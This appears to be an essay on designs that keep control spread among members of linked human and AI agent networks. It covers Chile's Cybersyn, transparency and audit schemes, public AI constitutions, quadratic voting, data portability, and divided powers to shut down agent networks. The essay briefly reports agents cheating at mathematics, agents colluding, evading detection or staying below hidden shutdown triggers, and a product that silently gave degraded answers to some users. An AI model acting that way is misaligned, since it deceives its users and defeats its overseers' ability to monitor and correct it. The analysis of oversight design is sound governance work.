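| What researchers would need to show | Why it matters |
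|---|---|
| They can say which agents belong to the collective | Otherwise they might credit it with anything that any AI system achieves |
| It solves new problems in many fields far better than the best organisations do | One impressive result doesn't establish general ability |
| It also outperforms the best single model with the same computing power | A large network may succeed only because it uses more chips |
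| Its advantage shrinks when they cut the links between agents | Otherwise it may be just a large number of separate tools |

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't provide this evidence, because one company organised all the agents to work on a single problem. Dispersed agents with different owners and goals would probably find it much harder to coordinate.

RAND argues that, whether or not the result is called superintelligence, rules that apply only to the leading laboratories will miss many of the risks, because open-weight models and agents are already widespread and largely uncontrolled. A model that anyone can download makes it harder for one company to dominate, but no one can recall it if people or agents use it to cause harm.

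## Which designs keep control spread among the members?

Members share control of a linked group if they can inspect its rules, check what it relays, change how it works, use agents that serve them, and leave with their data and contacts. An operator can grant these powers and later revoke them, so a design protects members only if the powers are hard to take away. Engineers in Chile tried to build such protection into a national computer network more than fifty years ago, but the network's staff bypassed it.

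### Chile's Project Cybersyn

The socialist Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and began to nationalise major industries. His officials soon struggled to manage them, and in 1971 they asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. Allende wanted a system that would decentralise decisions and involve workers, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006).

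Beer's design, Project Cybersyn, linked the nationalised firms to a single computer in Santiago. Engineers chose about five figures to watch in each factory, such as its use of energy or raw materials. The factory would send these figures once a day by telex, a network of machines that type messages to one another. If a figure left its normal range, the computer would warn that factory's manager and nobody else. The manager would then have a fixed time to solve the problem. If the problem remained after that, the warning would go to the industry's committee, and then to CORFO, the state development agency. Beer called the choice of time limit "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave the factory more independence and a shorter one let the centre help sooner.

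This protection depended on the restraint of the staff at the centre, who saw every warning first. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO without notifying the managers. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, quotes a slightly different account from Medina's later book, in which staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at once. In both versions, the manager lost the protected time. Shalizi points out that the software would now run on a phone, so every manager could have a copy. The centre would then learn of a problem only when the time limit expired or the manager asked for help, whether or not its staff showed restraint.

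The factories also got little in return for their data. According to the writer Alex Harrowell, many sent their reports late, so they received warnings about events that had already happened. This gave them even less reason to report on time.

In October 1972, 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against Allende's government. Officials used the network's telex machines to find out which roads were open and where fuel was short, and a senior energy official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks still loyal to the government. It carried about 2,000 messages a day. In *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her book, Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it bought time and a better bargaining position, but notes that officials seem not to have used the statistical software, and that the strike ended with a political compromise that brought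 military officers into the cabinet.

The part of the system that worked in the strike therefore let the centre direct resources quickly, but it had none of the protections for factories. A few weeks later, a team member wrote to Beer, "The growth of our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination."

Beer wanted workers to help run the system, but engineers often ignored them and dealt with management, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Medina concludes that the new tools tended to entrench the kind of management that had disempowered workers before Allende. In Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), she still presents the project as evidence that a state can shape technology to benefit society. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2015), an anarchist review of her book, objects that Beer's kind of freedom lets people do as they wish only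 while the state can easily neutralise the effects. This objection is unfair to the design as planned, which would have let managers keep the centre out by fixing problems in time, but it is close to what happened.

Beer warned in 1973 that if a government took his tools without the rest of the plan, they could become "instruments of oppression". The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had already invited him to build similar systems. Chile's military overthrew Allende that September, tried to understand the project, and dismantled its control room.

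### Inspecting the rules

Publishing a system's code and data lets outsiders run it themselves. X does this for Community Notes, so a volunteer who thinks a note should have appeared can download the ratings and recalculate its score. If X secretly changed the formula, outsiders would get different results and could expose the change. Code alone is a weaker safeguard. When X published much of the code for its main feed in 2023, it left out the underlying data, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the rankings.

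An owner that publishes everything can still change the rules. X could lower the score a note needs to be shown from 0.40 to 0.30, and volunteers would see the change but couldn't stop it. xAI was already publishing Grok's instructions by July 2025, but that didn't prevent the chatbot from praising Hitler that month.

A waiting period would make publication more useful. If changes took effect 30 days after the operator announced them, except in emergencies, members could object or leave beforehand. Someone other than the operator would have to enforce the delay and decide what counts as an emergency, since Cybersyn's delay failed when only the centre's staff backed it.

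### Checking what the system relayed

Members of a conversational swarm need a way to compare what people said with what the AI passed on. An auditor could check a random sample. If the software drops or distorts a share p of the messages, the chance that a sample of n messages includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of messages go wrong, a sample of 150 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling therefore catches error-prone software but rarely catches an operator who drops a single decisive objection out of 10,000 messages. A sample of 150 would include that objection only 1.5% of the time.

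The person who made the objection could check it far more easily. The system could give each member a receipt showing which rooms received their remarks and in what words. But the receipt wouldn't show whether the agent had surrounded a remark with ten rebuttals. In a workplace, receipts could also help an employer trace criticism to an employee.

Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, used a simpler method for official meetings, publishing transcripts after giving participants ten working days to correct them. Participants could fix misquotations before they spread, but they could also remove remarks they regretted or make private deals elsewhere.

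Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), suggests building this kind of check into the discussion. An AI facilitator would interview 3 to 300 people separately, show them its summary, and revise it when they complained. This is a good way to catch distortions that people notice. But if the summary left out an argument, members who had never heard it couldn't complain, so the person who made it would have to.

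### Can the public change the rules?

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in asking citizens to shape rules online. In 2014, students occupied its parliament over a trade agreement with China. Afterwards, a minister asked volunteers from g0v, a community of programmers who build public services, to help create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws. In 2015, vTaiwan participants used Polis to debate Uber. Their votes showed opposing camps that still agreed on some points, such as insurance for drivers. The government adopted several of these points in new rules the next year.

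vTaiwan could not compel the government to do anything. Its organisers counted 26 issues by 2018 and said that about four-fifths had led to government action, but officials chose which questions to bring and which results to act on. They could also stop using it, and its use declined after the first few years. Taiwan's official petition site, Join, places a firmer duty on the government, because a ministry has to reply publicly to any petition with 5,000 signatures. The reply can still be a refusal.

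In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and held an online assembly of about 450 people on scam advertisements. Random invitations make it harder for a lobby to pack the meeting, though the ministry still chose the question. That summer, parliament passed a law that required platforms to do more to verify advertisers. The assembly may well have strengthened the case for the law, but the ministry probably already wanted one when it asked about scams.

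Companies have tried similar exercises with AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform. Staff turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles like the one Anthropic uses in training, and trained a model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. In tests, the model showed less bias in nine social categories than one trained on the company's constitution, and performed about as well as that model in language and mathematics.

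Anthropic kept its own constitution and added one principle from the public's, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution written by its own staff, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its rules in 2025 and also decided for itself which suggestions to adopt. The Collective Intelligence Project has gone on to survey people in many countries about AI. These exercises show that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model, but so far the companies have treated the results as advice.

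*Plurality* (2024), a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and dozens of contributors, proposes a more ambitious programme. It uses "plurality" to mean technology that helps people cooperate across social differences while keeping those differences. It supports tools such as Polis, and also quadratic voting, in which members get a budget of credits and spend n² credits to cast n votes on an issue. If 60 people mildly favour a plan and spend one credit each for one vote, while 40 strongly oppose it and spend nine each for three votes, the plan fails by 120 votes to 60. A minority can therefore protect what matters most to it, but it has fewer credits left for other issues. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to rank spending bills.

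The method is easy to cheat if nobody checks who the voters are. A person with nine credits can buy three votes, but the same person with nine fake accounts and one credit in each gets nine votes. Real people can also gain by trading support. If two people each spend 16 credits on their own cause, each cause gets four votes. If both put eight credits on each cause, each cause gets 5.7. Weyl and others have proposed giving less weight to votes from people with close connections, to reduce the gain from such deals. Somebody would then have to keep a map of who is connected to whom, and would have some control over how much each vote counts.

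### Agents that serve their users, and their conspiracies

An AI agent can help its user resist an operator by reading the rules, comparing offers or noticing that an objection has disappeared. This works only if the agent acts in the user's interest, and the company that supplies it may have other interests. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Users who got a poor answer would have had no way to tell whether the model had made a mistake or had been instructed to answer badly. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected.

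Forethought sketches a negotiation in which each side has its own agent and a neutral system acts as mediator, carrying proposals between them. The mediator could hear both sides' secrets, such as the lowest wage a worker would accept, and suggest a deal without revealing them. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably pursue its user's real interests instead of pleasing the user in the short term, that current systems aren't secure enough for high stakes, and that people will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. Separate agents would offer less protection if they and the mediator all ran on one company's model, because that company could influence all of them.

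Better coordination could help large groups resist a powerful few, as Forethought hopes, but it could also help a few people conspire. Suppose a plotter needs ten helpers and one person in ten would agree. The plotter would have to approach about 100 people. If each of the 90 who refuse has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them does is about 1%. Forethought also describes a matching service that would search people's private wishes and reveal only enough to show whether a contact was worth pursuing. Such a service could connect the plotter with the ten willing helpers without alerting the other 90 people.

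The same service could help dissidents find each other under a dictator, who would also regard them as conspirators. Forethought accepts that coordination tools could enable price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, but expects the benefits to outweigh the harms if developers choose carefully which tools to build. It isn't yet confident which tools those are. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that AI agents may learn to evade detection, and that their harmful collusion can be hard to tell from useful cooperation. A reasonable starting point would be to make tools for public deliberation widely available but be much more cautious with confidential matchmaking, since plotters need secrecy more than large groups do, and large groups can usually organise in the open.

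### Leaving with data and contacts

The right to leave a network is of little use if everyone else stays. Someone who downloads their messages and closes their account keeps the messages but can no longer use the network to reach the people who wrote them. Open protocols and interoperability rules are meant to solve this by letting people on different services stay connected.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, runs on an open protocol that separates a person's identity from the company that stores the posts. Users can move their accounts to another host and keep their followers, because the followers' apps use the identity to find the new host. Outsiders can also write their own rankings of posts, so users don't have to accept the company's feed. In August 2025, Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi instead of complying with a state law on age checks. The block did not apply to other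 companies' apps that used the same protocol, so people there could still reach the network.

Most users had nevertheless stayed on the company's own servers, and the right to move may not restrain an operator much if few people use it. The company also ran the directory that most identities depend on, though in 2025 it announced a plan to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association. Moving is harder if the old host refuses to cooperate, unless the user has already saved a backup and a recovery key, which few people do when they don't expect a dispute.

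The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users continuous access to their own data in a form that other services can use. WhatsApp and Messenger also have to exchange messages with smaller services that ask for a connection, while keeping the messages encrypted. WhatsApp opened its first connections in Europe in November 2025, with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket.

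This duty helps only if rivals want the connection and users turn it on. The messaging services Signal and Threema declined to connect because they did not want to weaken their privacy protections. The duty also applies only to messaging, although the law required the European Commission to consider extending it to social networks. It therefore doesn't give someone who leaves Facebook for a rival the right to keep exchanging posts with friends who stay.

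### Who can switch off an agent network?

A network of AI agents needs a way to stop members that cheat or cause harm. In the Google DeepMind experiment where some of 100 agents began cheating at mathematics, Clark reports that others tried to counter the cheaters but lacked the tools. If every agent could expel others, the cheaters might expel the honest ones, so most proposals give such powers to an authority above the agents.

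*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a system in which owners would have to register each agent in a central directory, under a legally verified name, before it could trade. A permanent record would store the agents' decisions. Each entry would contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes would no longer match if someone altered an old one. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop agents when activity rose suddenly, and authorised overseers could shut agents down. Agents that broke the rules could lose their credentials and any money they had deposited.

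These powers would make it easier to trace and stop harm. But whoever held them could also exclude a rival, see who deals with whom, or freeze the residents' agents the night before a town votes on its street. Tomašev and his co-authors want several independent bodies to oversee the network, but they leave open how to keep those bodies accountable.

Their proposal also conflicts with members' right to inspect the rules. Agents that knew what triggered a shutdown could stay just below the limit, so the researchers recommend keeping the triggers hidden and changing them. But then a user whose agent stops working can't tell whether the shutdown was justified or an abuse. One compromise would be to show the triggers to an outside court and publish every shutdown, with reasons, after a short delay.

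Registration might also miss the worst offenders while honest owners accept surveillance. According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, the researchers acknowledge that identifiers can be copied or forged and that no such system exists on the necessary scale.

Dividing the power to shut agents down would make it harder to abuse. Suppose each of five overseers has a 10% chance of wanting to stop the network for a bad reason and a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the chances of a wrongful shutdown and of a failure to shut down in an emergency depend on how many overseers have to agree.

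| Who can stop the network | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of no stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five together | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five reduces both dangers compared with a single overseer. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses a similar rule for the master key that protects the internet's directory of names. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must attend before anyone can use the key there.

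These figures assume that the overseers are independent. If one government appoints all five, or all five rely on the same AI system for advice, the chance of abuse goes back towards 10%. A majority may also react too slowly to a fast-moving failure. The rules could therefore let any one overseer pause the network for an hour, but require three to extend the pause and a court to ban an agent permanently. Short wrongful pauses would be more common, so an overseer who caused several should lose that power.

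Other powers need different arrangements.

| Power | One way to divide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering agents | Several registries, any of which can admit an agent | The laxest registry sets the standard |
| Reading records | Owners keep the records, and an auditor needs a court's permission to open them | Investigations are slow, and an owner may destroy evidence |
| Certifying agents as safe | Competing certifiers under public supervision | Owners may choose the most lenient one |
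| Setting the rules | An elected body separate from the overseers | It may depend on the overseers for information |

*Plurality* offers another way to register people, in which several communities that know a person, such as an employer, a school and a local club, vouch for them. No single registry could then erase someone's identity. But newcomers and people with few connections would find it harder to join, and AI agents have no such communities to vouch for them, so their owners would have to register instead. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes separating powers in economies of agents, adds that safety certificates should not put owners who comply at a disadvantage. If checks make an agent slower and more expensive, owners will have a reason to trade where nobody checks.

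Some writers would rather have one strong authority with a narrow task. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence, perhaps created under a treaty between the United States and China, that would protect people from violence and theft and otherwise mostly leave them alone. But it would also have to preserve its monopoly on force, and its narrow mandate would not limit what it could do. If it misunderstood its task, nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

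The Intelligence Curse proposes building technical defences against catastrophe, which would reduce the need for such an authority. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make it less dangerous to let many people use a capable model. This avoids the conflict where the defences work, but some dangers may arrive before the defences are ready.

A middle course gives each power to the body that knows most about the problem. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes Alex Chalmers, who argues that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities should govern how people use AI in their own fields, while states handle a few larger dangers such as the theft of the most powerful models. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. In an agent network, a medical body might decide what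 a diagnostic agent may do, while only a national authority could order a general shutdown.

Chalmers concedes that even with such checks, a handful of companies control the most powerful models. Konwinski wants public and private funders to give independent researchers enough computing power to work at the same level as these companies, in a shared institution that no company owns. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest laboratories, so most agents would probably still run on models that those companies could change.
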